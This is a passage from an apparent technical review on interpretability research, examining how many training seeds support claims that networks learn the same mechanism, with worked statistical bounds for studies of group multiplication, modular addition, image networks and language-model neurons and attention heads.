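The 56 runs are weaker evidence for the weak claim than they appear. For any one recipe, four agreeing runs give a lower bound of only 47%. The earlier bound of 81% doesn't apply to recipes in general, because Chughtai and colleagues chose the groups instead of drawing them at random. The published figures are also averages over four seeds, which could hide an exception. In transformers trained on addition modulo 118, keeping only the terms that the algorithm predicts raised the average loss from almost zero to 0.26, so the account seems incomplete for that recipe.

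They also trained 50 networks on S₅ with one architecture and counted the representations each had learned. The most common number was two, usually the sign and standard representations, but some networks had more. Two runs with different representations are enough to reject strong universality. None of the 50 networks learned the six-dimensional representation, but the 95% upper bound on its share is 1 − 0.05^(1/50), or 5.8%, so it could appear in up to about one run in 17.

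### Cosets instead of matrices

*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2024) used the same task and architecture with more runs, 128 on S₅ and 100 on S₆, and came to a different conclusion. Stander, Yu and colleagues found no sign that the networks multiply matrices, except for the sign representation, where the matrices are single numbers. They argued instead that the networks sort shuffles into cosets.

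A subgroup is a smaller group inside the full one, such as the 24 shuffles in S₅ that leave the fifth card in place. Combining each member of a subgroup with the same shuffle gives a coset, for example the 24 shuffles that move the fifth card to the first position.

Suppose the network has to detect whether two shuffles together move the card in place 5 to place 1. The first shuffle moves that card to some place, and the second moves a card from some place to place 1. The answer is yes exactly when those two places are the same. In an example from Stander and colleagues, the neuron assigns the values −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4 to the five places for one shuffle and the opposite values for the other, then adds the values for the two places. The sum is zero exactly when the places match.

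These neurons output zero whenever the sum is negative, so a single neuron misses half the mismatches. Another neuron with the signs reversed detects the rest. With detectors for all 25 combinations of starting and final place, the network can identify every shuffle in S₅ without multiplying any matrices.

Over 99.2% of the neurons showed this pattern to some degree. In their key ablation, Stander and colleagues removed the neurons that did not show it. Accuracy stayed the same in 126 of the 128 S₅ networks and fell to 99% and 98% in the other two. The 95% interval for the share of runs that lose accuracy is about 0.2% to 5.5%. By the one-sided bound for studies with two exceptions, the result supports a claim that at least 95% of runs keep their accuracy.

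The test is easy to pass, though, because if fewer than 0.8% of neurons lack the pattern, the ablation removed only about one of the 128 neurons in an average network. A stricter version with a much tighter cut-off is more informative. It removed 24 neurons from the median network, and at least three quarters of the networks still had perfect accuracy.

Stander and colleagues also replaced the rule that sets a neuron's negative sums to zero with one that makes them positive, so that a single neuron could detect every mismatch. The average loss fell from about two millionths to less than one trillionth. The coset account predicts this improvement, and they argue that the matrix account does not.

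### Why more runs did not settle the dispute

Stander and colleagues had more than twice as many S₅ runs as Chughtai and colleagues, but their disagreement didn't come from the number of runs. Both accounts predict many of the same measurements, so repeating those measurements in more networks can't show which is right.

The output scores are the clearest case. For the standard representation of S₅, the trace of a shuffle's matrix equals the number of cards that the shuffle leaves in place, minus one. Undoing c after ab leaves a card in place exactly when ab and c move it to the same position. The score in step 3 of the matrix algorithm is therefore

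trace of ρ(abc⁻¹) = (number of cards that ab and c move to the same place) − 1.

A network that uses cosets can score c by counting the cosets that contain both ab and c. For the cosets in the example, this count is the number of cards that ab and c move to the same place. The two algorithms give scores that differ by 1 for every possible answer, so they rank the answers in the same order. A strong correlation between a network's scores and the traces is therefore consistent with both algorithms.

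If both accounts make a result almost certain, observing it barely changes the odds between them, even when it appears in all 128 networks. The same problem arose with the two parity networks of He and colleagues until the experimenter recorded an interior unit.

Interventions can have this weakness too. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network in which, they argue, the coset account cannot hold, and the results went in the same direction. The interventions could have refuted the coset account, but passing them is only weak evidence for it. The 95% figure is a bound on how often networks pass the ablation, and networks with a different mechanism might also pass it.

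### An account that covers both patterns

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks with the same architecture on S₅. All the networks they examined showed both the pattern that Chughtai and colleagues had reported and the one that Stander and colleagues had reported. Wu and colleagues explained this with geometry.

The four-card version is easiest to picture. Label the corners of a tetrahedron 1 to 4. Every shuffle of four cards then corresponds to a rotation or reflection that moves the corners in the same way, and a matrix can describe that movement. For five cards, the corners are five evenly spaced points in four dimensions. Each neuron's weight for a shuffle g has the form

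aᵀρ(g)b,

where b is one of the corners and a is a fixed direction. The formula gives the position of corner b along the direction a after g has moved it.

Because the value comes from a matrix of the representation, it shows the pattern in Chughtai and colleagues' account. It also depends only on where the shuffle sends b, so it is the same for every shuffle that sends b to a given corner, and those shuffles form a coset. Wu and colleagues proved that any weights with both patterns must have this form. The earlier papers had each identified a real property of the weights, but neither explained how the neurons combine to produce the answer.

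The geometry also explains why, in the 50 earlier runs, networks learned one of S₅'s two four-dimensional representations much more often than the other. The common one needs five points and at least 25 neurons, while the other needs ten points and at least 100 neurons. Across all the representations, the ranking by how often networks learned them follows the number of points rather than the dimension. This gives a reason to expect the six-dimensional representation to be rare, which its absence from the 50 runs could not provide by itself.

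Wu and colleagues compared the accounts by turning them into proofs about each network's accuracy. Their program takes a network and an explanation of it, and builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly. It then checks the idealised network's answers and calculates how far the real network could differ from it, which gives a guaranteed minimum accuracy for the real network. If the explanation leaves out too much, the possible difference is so large that the guarantee is useless.

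Wu and colleagues used the combined account to guarantee an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the 100 networks, in about a third of the time needed to try every input. The coset account gave no guarantee for any of the networks. The matrix account did not specify how the neurons carry out the multiplication, and Wu and colleagues could not get a useful guarantee from it either.

As with the parity networks, the mechanism share depends on the criterion. If a network only has to show both patterns, all 100 qualify and the lower bound on *p* is 97%. If the combined account has to guarantee 95% accuracy, 45 qualify and the interval for *p* is 35% to 55%. Wu and colleagues say they understand only about half of the networks.

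Some of the failures seem to reflect real differences between networks. In many of the failed cases, the direction a varied from neuron to neuron, or neurons for some pairs of corners were missing. But a failed proof is weak evidence against an explanation, because the program may overestimate how far the real network could differ from the ideal one. The study made progress with fewer S₅ runs than Stander and colleagues had because it used a test that gave different results for the rival accounts.

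### Clocks and pizzas

Modular addition produced a separate dispute. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compared two kinds of transformer trained to add modulo 59: a standard one-layer model and a version with constant attention, always weighting both inputs equally. The standard network appeared to use Nanda and colleagues' algorithm, which Zhong and colleagues called the clock. The other appeared to use a new algorithm, the pizza.

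Both algorithms start by placing the numbers on a circle. The clock algorithm adds the angles of the two inputs, which requires multiplying cosines and sines. The pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between the two points and checks which line through the centre it falls on. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line.

| Pair | Sum (mod 12) | Direction of the midpoint | Distance from the centre |
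|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 1 | 15° | 0.97 |
| 5 and 8 | 1 | 195° | 0.71 |
| 3 and 10 | 1 | 15° | 0.26 |
| 1 and 7 | 8 | none | 0 |
| 2 and 8 | 10 | none | 0 |

The directions 15° and 195° are opposite ends of one line. Finding the line requires only absolute values, which are easy to build from ordinary neurons. This method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is always the centre. The network can't distinguish 1 + 7 from 2 + 8, for example. Pizza networks make up for this by using several circles with different frequencies. Zhong and colleagues measured 33% accuracy when they kept only one circle in a pizza network, and 91% with three.

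The scores of the two algorithms differ by a single factor:

clock: cos(2πk(a + b − c)/n)

pizza: |cos(πk(a − b)/n)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/n).

In a pizza network, the score of the correct answer therefore depends on the difference between the inputs. Zhong and colleagues measured this with distance irrelevance, the ratio of the score's variation among pairs with the same difference to its variation among all pairs. A lower ratio means the score depends more on the difference. The ratio was 0.85 for their clock network and 0.17 for their pizza network.

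They then trained many networks whose attention ranged from constant to fully learned, and in some experiments also varied the width. Networks with weak attention learned the pizza algorithm, while those with strong attention learned the clock algorithm. The boundary between the two was fairly sharp and moved as the networks became wider. They concluded that small changes to the setup can change which algorithm a network learns, and that some networks may combine both.

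This map covers only some of the networks Zhong and colleagues trained. Of the one-layer transformers, 34% arranged the numbers in circles clear enough to count, as did between 6% and 12% of the networks with two to four layers. The others laid out the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues mostly left analyzing them for later. Each run also had its own randomly chosen settings, so the map can't show how often any one recipe produces a clock. Aoyama and colleagues' map of induction heads has the same limit.

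### A good fit to the wrong formula

Showing that a formula accounts for most of the variance in a network's outputs is not enough to tell a clock from a pizza, although researchers often support explanations this way. The pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the outputs of Zhong and colleagues' pizza network, but the clock formula explained about 75%, so someone who had tried only the clock formula might have accepted it.

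Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, measured how much the clock and pizza formulas overlap, using artificial outputs that follow each formula exactly. Clock terms explained 81% of the variance in the pizza outputs, and pizza terms explained the same share in the clock outputs. In their real networks, which added modulo 31, clock terms explained only 57% under ordinary training, so by explained variance alone, the artificial pizza outputs would look more like a clock than the real networks' outputs do.

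Two other statistics do separate the algorithms. One is the gain in explained variance from adding pizza terms to a fit that already includes clock terms. The gain was 19 percentage points for artificial pizza outputs, but at most 0.12 points for the real networks, about as much as for random noise. The other is distance irrelevance, which was at least 0.97 in every network. Sager and colleagues concluded that none of the networks used the pizza algorithm.

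Networks were trained with 13 learning rules, mostly with three seeds each. Each rule combined an optimizer with a way of computing each neuron's error signal. All 13 led to the same general kind of computation, but spread it over different numbers of neurons. Ordinary training used the equivalent of about 154 of the 256 neurons in a layer, and a modified rule used about 254. The number varied much less between seeds than between rules, so running more seeds with one rule would have missed the main source of variation in circuit size. Even when three seeds agreed, the lower bound for any one rule was only 37%.

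### One template for both algorithms

McCracken and colleagues argued that clocks and pizzas are two ways of carrying out one abstract algorithm. The algorithm resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which reconstructs a number from its remainders. Suppose a number from 0 to 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. The numbers that fit the first remainder are 3, 10, 17 and so on, and those that fit the second are 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 is on both lists, so the number must be 10.

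Neurons can narrow down the answer in a similar way. In addition modulo 66, a neuron with frequency 11 responds equally to all numbers that leave the same remainder when divided by 6. These numbers form an exact coset. Since 67 is prime, addition modulo 67 has no such cosets, but a neuron with frequency 11 still responds most strongly to numbers at similar points in its cycle. McCracken and colleagues call such a set an approximate coset. Each frequency only narrows down the answer, but several together identify it.

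They proved that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. For a modulus of 59, their formula implies that six randomly chosen frequencies are enough to give the correct answer a 95% chance of beating every other answer by at least a tenth of its own score.

To test the account, the researchers trained networks with one to four layers over a grid of architectures, settings, seeds and moduli. In many settings, the networks stayed fully accurate when the researchers replaced the neurons' activity with simple waves fitted to it. Networks trained with a modulus of 66 also favored frequencies that give exact cosets, as the account predicts.

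This is good evidence for a shared template, but the template is deliberately broad. McCracken and colleagues compare it to a search procedure that programmers can write with different data structures. Both the clock and pizza algorithms fit it, so a high share of networks can fit the template and still differ in their details. McCracken and colleagues also conjecture that networks use approximate cosets for every group, but their own experiments cover only modular addition, and they rely on Stander and colleagues' work for shuffles.

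### 703 networks or 2,812

*On the geometry and topology of representations*, published by an overlapping team in December 2025, goes further by arguing that the clock, as Zhong and colleagues described it, does not arise naturally in practice. It compares four architectures: the clock and pizza transformers, a simple network that adds the two inputs' vectors, and another that places them side by side.

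For each neuron in the first hidden layer, the researchers found the pair of inputs that produced the strongest response. In the first three architectures, most of these pairs were two equal or nearly equal numbers. In the side-by-side networks, the pairs were spread widely. The paper proves that, under some assumptions about the neurons, these patterns correspond to two shapes. If each neuron responds to both inputs in the same way, the layer arranges all input pairs on a flat disc, like the midpoints in the pizza algorithm. If each neuron responds to them independently, the layer arranges the pairs on a torus (the surface of a doughnut), which becomes the disc when flattened.

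The most direct evidence is that two networks that Zhong and colleagues had published, one clock and one pizza, contained the same disc. As with the shuffles, measuring existing networks in a new way changed the interpretation more than training new ones had.

The torus also affects how to interpret Sager and colleagues' result. Their networks receive the two inputs side by side, and *On the geometry and topology of representations* reports high distance irrelevance in such networks. The high values are therefore evidence against the pizza algorithm, but they don't show that the networks use the clock algorithm.

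The paper is inconsistent about its sample size. The main text describes 703 networks drawn from the four architectures, but two appendices say the researchers trained 703 networks of each architecture, or 2,812 in total. The discrepancy makes little difference to a bound on the mechanism share. If all the networks of one architecture had some property, the lower bound on the share of networks with that property would be 99.6% with 703 runs and 98.3% with 176, a quarter of 703.

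### Significant differences and equivalence margins

The main text calls the clock and pizza architectures "almost indistinguishable" in how far their neurons' preferred pairs are from equal numbers. Yet every significance test between the two found a difference, with p-values below 0.01. These results are compatible because, with enough data, a test can detect a difference too small to matter, and two architectures rarely produce exactly the same distribution.

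The researchers measured these differences with the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between distributions that is zero if they are identical. The table compares the clock and pizza architectures on four measurements. For reference, it also gives the distance between the two simple networks, which everyone agrees are different. The percentages are rough because the measure's scale can depend on the data.

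| Measurement | Clock and pizza | The two simple networks | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs that produce each neuron's strongest response | 0.034 | 0.289 | 12% |
| Distance of those inputs from equal numbers | 0.071 | 0.951 | 7% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.21 | 1.25 | 17% |
| Gradient symmetry | 0.78 | 1.35 | 58% |

Gradient symmetry measures whether small changes to the two inputs affect the outputs in the same way. Zhong and colleagues introduced it to distinguish clocks, which multiply their inputs, from pizzas. The paper's own table labels the difference between the two architectures on this measure "very strong". An appendix also reports that some neurons in the clock transformers contain the kind of term that multiplication produces. The architectures may share the disc but differ in how much multiplication their attention performs.

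Another problem with the p-values in the first two rows is that the tests treated neurons from the same run as independent. For the strongest responses, the researchers sampled 20,000 points per architecture. The uncertainty about the number of runs matters here. If neurons in the same run had a correlation of 0.1, 20,000 points from 703 runs would be equivalent to about 5,300 independent neurons, and 20,000 points from 176 runs to about 1,600.

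To claim that the two architectures are equivalent, the researchers would need to set an equivalence margin in advance. They might, for example, ignore any difference smaller than a fifth of the distance between the two simple networks. The estimates in the first three rows would fall within that margin, and the one for gradient symmetry would be far outside it. The researchers would therefore also have to choose which measurement the margin applies to, because a claim that the hidden layers have the same shape could pass while a claim that the networks process their inputs in the same way would fail.

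## What seed studies of image networks and language models have found

Researchers can write down a candidate algorithm for modular addition and test it on every input, but nobody can do that for a whole image classifier or language model. Seed studies of these networks therefore usually compare something narrower, such as single units, attention heads or answers to test questions. Their samples range from two runs to several hundred, and the large samples all come from small or partly retrained models.

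### Matching units across image networks

In 2015, Li and colleagues trained four networks, each with five convolutional layers, in which every unit detects one small pattern anywhere in a picture. For each unit in one network, they found the most correlated unit in the same layer of another. In the first layer, which has 96 units, these correlations ranged from nearly 1, for pairs that were almost exact copies, to about 0.3, for pairs that had little in common.

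Li and colleagues then allowed each unit only one partner. Most strong pairs survived, but many weak ones became much weaker. They suggested that networks may devote different numbers of units to the same thing. If one network has six units for faces and another has five, the sixth ends up with an almost unrelated partner. They also found that groups of units covered similar regions of activity even when individual units did not match, which fits this explanation. On average, matches were best in the first layer and worst in the fourth.

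These scores are based on the best of 96 to 384 candidates, and Li and colleagues did not report a chance level for them. Accidental correlations are a minor concern with so many test pictures. A comparison with untrained networks would have been more useful, because their units may also correlate simply from receiving the same pictures.

The detailed matching compares one pair of networks. If a unit in the first network has a near-perfect partner in the second, that counts as only one confirming run, so the lower bound on the share of runs that learn the unit is 5%. Partners in all three other networks would raise it to 37%. A single unit without a partner is enough to show that some runs lack it and that it is therefore not universal. But four networks are too few to establish that any feature nearly always appears.

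### Matching groups of units

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*, compared groups of units instead. They trained five networks for each of several architectures, on ImageNet photographs or the smaller CIFAR-10 pictures, and averaged the results over all ten pairs. Their measure was maximum matching similarity, described earlier. It counts a unit x as reproduced by a set of units Y if

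dist(z<sub>x</sub>, span(z<sub>Y</sub>)) ≤ ε|z<sub>x</sub>|,

where z<sub>x</sub> lists the unit's activity on all the inputs, span(z<sub>Y</sub>) contains every weighted combination of the units in Y, and ε is a tolerance between 0 and 1.

In deep networks, the similarity was almost zero for most convolutional layers. It was higher near the input and the output, but Wang and colleagues thought this had simple explanations. Units near the input have few weights and receive the same pictures, so they cannot differ much. Layers near the output must resemble each other if both networks usually give the right answer. In an experiment with less accurate networks, the similarity near the output disappeared.

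Wang and colleagues asked whether the networks really differed or the measure was poor. The measure is strict, which is part of the answer. Suppose every unit draws 90% of its variance from patterns that both networks share and 10% from patterns of its own. Each unit's distance from the other network's span is then at least √0.1, or about 32%, of its length. With a tolerance of 30%, no unit matches and the similarity is zero, although the layers share most of their activity. A year later, Kornblith and colleagues used CKA to match corresponding layers almost perfectly in a different set of image networks.

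The scores varied little between pairs, so five runs give a fair estimate of the typical score for each architecture. Five runs could still easily miss a rarer kind of network.

### Whether image networks share a preferred basis

The units of a layer define a set of directions in its activity, called a basis. Two networks could represent the same things along different directions, as in the rotated toy network described earlier. Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, asked whether the basis matters within a network and whether separate runs arrive at the same one.

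To test whether a layer's basis matters, Brown and colleagues took an image classifier with 92% accuracy and randomly rotated the activity of its first layer. They froze that layer, retrained the later ones, and repeated the procedure layer by layer. Accuracy fell about as much as when the frozen layers had random weights. If any basis were as good as another, the later layers could have learned to undo the rotations.

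To test whether separate runs share a basis, researchers paired the units of two networks one to one and averaged the match over all layers. Making the networks up to 32 times as wide barely changed the result. At all but the narrowest widths, two untrained networks matched better than two trained ones. This may be because training specialises the units, while untrained units probably all respond to simple properties such as brightness. A moderate correlation between units in two trained networks is therefore weak evidence that training led both to the same feature.

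Successfully averaging the weights of two wide networks doesn't show that their units correspond, because wide networks tolerate noise better. Earlier experiments had seemed to show that wide networks converge, because researchers could average two networks' weights with little loss of accuracy after reordering one network's units to match the other's. But Brown and colleagues found that averaging also did less harm in wider networks when nobody reordered the units, and even when one of the two networks was random.

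When a second network reused the first two blocks of layers from the first and kept them frozen, the units in the remaining layers matched much better. This is an easy way to produce comparable networks, but it narrows the population to runs that share those blocks. Each of these comparisons involves only two networks, so the evidence rests on the same pattern appearing at many widths, not on a large sample at any one width.

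### When seeds agree but the inputs are too few

Agreement between seeds can also give false confidence. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026) compares image networks with human brain scans, using five seeds for each of several learning rules. In an early visual area, untrained networks scored 0.031 higher than normally trained ones on agreement with the brain. The standard deviation between seeds was at most 0.006, so the order was stable across seeds.

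In a later visual area, every normally trained run scored above every untrained one. A Mann–Whitney test that counted only the variation among the five runs on each side would give a p-value of 2/252, or 0.008. But the choice of test pictures added far more uncertainty than the seeds did. The interval for the untrained score minus the trained score ran from −0.014 to 0.004, which includes zero. Different pictures could reverse a result that held across all the runs, so the multi-bootstrap resamples inputs as well as runs.

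The scores also compare each network with the brain, not with the other networks, so two networks could match the scans equally well for different reasons.

### Neurons that recur in GPT-2

Gurnee and colleagues looked for matching neurons in five GPT-2 medium models trained from different seeds. For each of the 98,304 neurons in one model, they found the neuron in each of the other four whose activity on 100 million tokens correlated with it most strongly. Only 1,253 neurons, about 1.3%, counted as universal, meaning that their correlation exceeded the baseline by more than 0.5. The share was also 1.3% in Pythia-160M, but 4.2% in GPT-2 small. GPT-2 small has only 36,864 neurons, but about 1,500 of them were universal, more than in the medium model.

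Searching so many candidates can produce high scores by chance, but with 100 million tokens the best accidental correlation between unrelated neurons would be below 0.001. Gurnee and colleagues used a more demanding baseline, in which they replaced the other model's neurons with random mixtures of the neurons in each layer, which hold the same information, and searched those for the best match. A neuron exceeds this baseline only if the other model has a similar individual neuron, rather than just the same information spread across many neurons.

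The low percentages therefore apply to single neurons and don't show that the models differ in 95% or more of what they represent. Researchers can use sparse autoencoders to look for features spread over several neurons, but the autoencoders' own instability complicates the comparison.

The neurons that did recur usually had clear meanings. Some responded to words beginning with a particular letter, some to medical text, and some to a token's position. Others had a recognisable effect on the output, such as making numbers between 1700 and 2050 less likely. They also tended to have large weights and to be active only occasionally. A researcher who studies the easiest neurons to interpret will therefore tend to pick ones that recur, and may overestimate how much of the network recurs.

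A neuron that matched well in one of the other models usually matched well in all four. For universal neurons, the best and worst of the four correlations differed by 0.105 on average. But four confirming runs give a lower bound of only 47% on the share of runs that have a given neuron. The 1.3% is precise for the model that supplied the neurons because it is based on thousands of them, but they don't show how much it would change if another seed were the starting point.

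### Attention heads in 1,210 training runs

Bali and colleagues ran the largest seed study of language-model components. They trained 24 small architectures 50 times each and two versions of GPT-2 small five times each. The small architectures had 2, 4 or 8 layers, with 8 or 16 attention heads per layer.

For each token, a head divides its attention among that token and the earlier ones, in shares that add up to 1. Bali and colleagues compared heads by these shares, which can be compared across runs even if the runs store information along different directions. The procedure has four steps.

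1. Choose one run as the anchor, and take one of its heads.
2. Compute the cosine similarity between its attention shares and those of every head in the same layer of another run, averaged over 100 prompts.
3. Keep the highest of these similarities.
4. Repeat this for all the other runs and average the results. This average is the head's stability.

In an eight-layer model with eight heads per layer, average stability was 1.0 in the first layer and about 0.70 in the fifth. Other architectures also tended to be least stable near the middle, and the gap between the most and least stable layers was wider in deeper models. GPT-2 small had the most layers, but it also had different training data and only five runs, so comparing the two-, four- and eight-layer models is a cleaner test of the effect of depth.

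#### Best matches without a chance level

The score takes the best of 8 to 16 candidates, and Bali and colleagues report it without a chance level. The chance level is well above zero, because attention shares are never negative and the first token can attend only to itself. Consider a head that always attends to the previous token and another that spreads its attention evenly. For a prompt of T tokens, their cosine similarity is

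√[(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/T)/T].

The two heads score 0.68 for five tokens and 0.30 for 50, even though they do quite different things. Bali and colleagues found that stability fell sharply as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens, which they attributed to more varied interactions between tokens. A falling chance level could account for part of the drop. On their main prompts, specified as 15 to 80 tokens long, these two heads would score between 0.47 and 0.25, so a stability of 0.70 probably reflects some real correspondence.

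The dip in stability in the middle layers is also hard to interpret, because heads within an early or late layer resembled each other more than heads within a middle layer did. A head is easier to match when the layer being searched contains several near-copies. Some of the first layer's high stability may therefore come from redundancy, and measuring how much would require a separate baseline for each layer.

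#### What an average of 0.70 can hide

Fifty runs could support a strong claim. If a head in the anchor had a counterpart in all 49 others, the lower bound on the share of runs that have it would be 94%. But an average can't show how many runs have a counterpart. A stability of 0.70 could mean that every run has a loosely similar head, which suggests one mechanism with some variation. It could also mean that half the runs have an exact copy and the best match in each of the others scores only 0.40, which suggests that about 50% of runs share the mechanism. To estimate *p*, a researcher would set a cut-off in advance and count the runs that pass it.

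#### Weight decay and the residual stream

Bali and colleagues also trained matching sets of models with weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every update. Weight decay made attention heads clearly more stable in the deeper models and in all the attention-only models, but hardly changed how well the models predicted text. Training recipes that produce similarly good models can therefore differ in how reproducible the models' components are.

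This may be because weight decay limits the growth of the weights. Layers with larger query weights, which help determine where a head attends, tended to be less stable. The correlation was negative in 25 of the 26 architectures, but eight of the 26 have only two layers, and a correlation across two points is always 1 or −1. In the other 18, it ranged from −0.03 to −0.96.

Some unstable heads were important. Bali and colleagues removed heads one at a time and measured how much worse the model's predictions became. Unstable heads tended to matter more in later layers than in early ones, although the correlations were small and noisy.

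They also found that the residual stream was more stable than the heads that write to it. This is plausible, since different sets of heads can add up to a similar total. But they measured the stream with a version of CKA and the heads with best-match cosines, and the two scales are not comparable. If each of the 100 prompts supplied one data point, even two independent sets of random noise in 512 units would have a linear CKA of about 0.84. Real activity and their version of CKA may give a different chance level, so judging the stream's stability would require a shuffled baseline.

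### Previous-token and induction heads across seeds

When a head's function is known, a researcher can look for it directly instead of matching whole attention patterns. Trott did this for previous-token heads in nine seeds of each of four Pythia sizes. Trott calculated each head's average share of attention to the preceding token and took the highest value in each model.

This value rose during training with the consistent timing described earlier. Curves from two seeds of the same model size had an average correlation of 0.99. Curves from models of different sizes still had a correlation of 0.95, so any two curves that rise once at roughly the same time will correlate highly, and the useful information is in the gap between 0.95 and 0.99. Larger models developed the heads slightly earlier and more sharply, and reached higher final values. The checkpoints around the rise were at steps 512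 and 1,000, so differences of a few hundred steps would be hard to see.

Position was less consistent, but that result depends more on the measure. When Trott divided a head's attention to the previous token by its attention to the current token, the findings about position changed but those about timing did not. Trott measured only where the heads attend, not what they contribute to the model's predictions.

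For one size, nine agreeing runs give a lower bound of 72% on the share of runs that develop such a head at about that time. Treating all 36 runs as one sample would raise the lower bound to 92%, but that bound would apply only to a population that mixes these four sizes in equal parts.

The result depends on how the mechanism is described. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) reports four training runs of a small language model, the original and three repeats. All four developed previous-token heads and induction heads, but two runs had one of each kind and the other two had two of each. The description "has an induction head" fits all four runs, which gives a lower bound of 47% for the share of runs it fits. "Has exactly one induction head" fits two of the four, and the 95% interval for its share is 7% to 93%.

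Induction heads also emerge at predictable times. Aoyama and colleagues fitted their formula for the time of emergence separately to each of their three seeds, and it predicted the observed times well in every case. But three runs per setting would usually miss any rare runs in which induction heads emerge late.

### Stable averages in PolyPythias

*PolyPythias* covers 50 runs, ten for each of five model sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. Average accuracy on multiple-choice tests was generally consistent between seeds. Small classifiers that predict information such as parts of speech and sentence structure from the models' activity also gave generally consistent results.

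The individual answers were less consistent. The paper measures agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement).

By the end of training, κ between one seed and the others was about 0.5. If each question has four options and models choose each option equally often, chance agreement is 25%, and a κ of 0.5 means that two runs give the same answer to about 62% of the questions. Two runs with the same accuracy can therefore disagree on more than a third of a test. As with Kim and colleagues' runs, this disagreement doesn't prove that the runs use different mechanisms.

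Agreement was highest, at about 0.7, around step 1,000, when the models had learned very little. The paper suggests they were all giving the same wrong default answer. Runs can therefore agree closely because of what they have not yet learned.

Two of the ten 410-million-weight runs were outliers, with lower accuracy and sudden jumps in their loss. This gives a 95% interval of 2.5% to 56% for the share of outliers at that size. None of the 40 smaller runs was an outlier, but this is only weak evidence that larger models are less stable. If two outliers fell at random among the 50 runs, both would be in runs of the same size 18% of the time.

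The paper also tracked statistics of the weights and grouped the checkpoints into five states. Stable runs passed through the states in order, while the two outliers departed from the sequence before their accuracy fell. This check for unusual runs takes little compute, but the method needed about 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps to predict final performance reliably.

One of its tests for outliers can find a single failed run but not a split of the runs into groups, a limit that matters for universality. The test flags a run whose accuracy is more than two standard deviations from the average for models of its size. If three of ten runs failed equally badly, each would be only about 1.5 standard deviations from the average, and the test would flag none of them.

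There is less evidence for larger models. In *Universality of LLM mechanisms across scale and diversity*, Smith, Reddy and Schwab trained variants of a language model with 1.7 billion weights. The variants differed in starting weights, data order or the sample of data. They made different predictions but became more alike during training. The abstract does not give the number of runs, so it can't be used to bound a share of runs.

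### Runs that split into groups

Some training recipes produce distinct kinds of network, and only large samples show this clearly. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, with 200 seeds for each model size. At many sizes, the runs formed two clusters, one that added the longer numbers well and one that added them badly. As the models grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually.

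We can learn more about the mechanism from a second task, because two known rules fit its training data. The models learned to turn statements into questions. For "The dog that is barking has eaten", English speakers move the main verb's auxiliary and ask "Has the dog that is barking eaten?" A cruder rule moves the first auxiliary and gives "Is the dog that barking has eaten?" Both rules fit every question in the training data, but they give different questions for the test sentences, so a model scores 100% on the test if it follows the English rule and 0% if it follows the cruder one.

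Zhao and colleagues trained each recipe with 80 random seeds. With six layers and a favourable mix of data, most runs scored 100% and some scored 0%. Those two groups must compute their answers differently, at least on the test sentences. With three layers, scores clustered around 70%, which suggests that the runs applied neither rule consistently. Average accuracy can't distinguish these cases, since a population with 70% perfect runs and 30% complete failures would also average 70%.

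Ordinary training measures can miss such a split. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024), an earlier paper by three of the same researchers, reports that training loss and accuracy on familiar sentences were consistent across seeds on the question task. On the unfamiliar sentences, some runs settled on one of the rules, while others kept swinging between them. Stopping one of these unstable runs a little earlier could have put it in another group. A claim about such a task needs both a fixed length of training and a rule for unstable runs.

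Zhao and colleagues also studied larger models by resetting the last attention layer and the output layer of Qwen2.5, a family of language models, and continuing to train them. They did 80 runs for each mixture of news text and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. When MMLU made up 5% of the data, most runs of the half-billion-weight model scored near zero because they did not answer in the required format. At 10%, some runs scored near zero and the others scored at least 25%, the score for guessing. When MMLU made up more than 20% of the data, all 80 runs scored roughly 25% or higher.

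All 80 runs succeeded, which supports a lower bound of 96% on the success rate, but only for runs that start from the same pretrained model. Most of the weights were identical at the start, so the result doesn't show how often training from scratch would lead to the same outcome.

The split remained in both the addition and the MMLU experiments when Zhao and colleagues used continuous measures of error, so it was not just a side effect of scoring answers as right or wrong. The loss on the training text, however, had a single smooth peak across the 80 Qwen runs.

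Image networks can also generalize differently from one seed to another. *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023) tested whether pretrained image models could learn to judge if two shapes are the same. Two of five seeds of one model did much worse than the others on all three sets of unfamiliar images, as did one of five seeds of another. Every run started from the same pretrained weights, so the order and grouping of the training examples must have caused the difference.

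### What five runs would have concluded

Suppose some runs of a recipe learn the general rule and others don't. The table shows what we would expect to see in a study of five runs, depending on the true share that learn the rule.

| True share that learn the rule | All five runs learn it | The five runs disagree | The median run has learned it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 94% | 50% |
| 70% | 17% | 83% | 84% |
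| 80% | 33% | 67% | 94% |
| 90% | 59% | 41% | 99% |
| 95% | 77% | 23% | 99.9% |

When one run in ten fails to learn the rule, all five runs will agree in most five-run studies. If one of the five fails, the 95% interval for the true success rate is 28% to 99.5%, which is too wide to justify dismissing the failure as a bad seed, as a researcher may be tempted to do.

Medians and means make the split between successful and failed runs harder to notice. The main results of the same-different study are medians of five seeds, and a median stays high even when two of the five runs fail. The split is visible in the appendix, which lists each seed separately. With a mean, four runs at 100% and one at zero give 80% with a standard error of 20 points. That looks like a noisy measurement of networks that score about 80%, although no run scored close to that.

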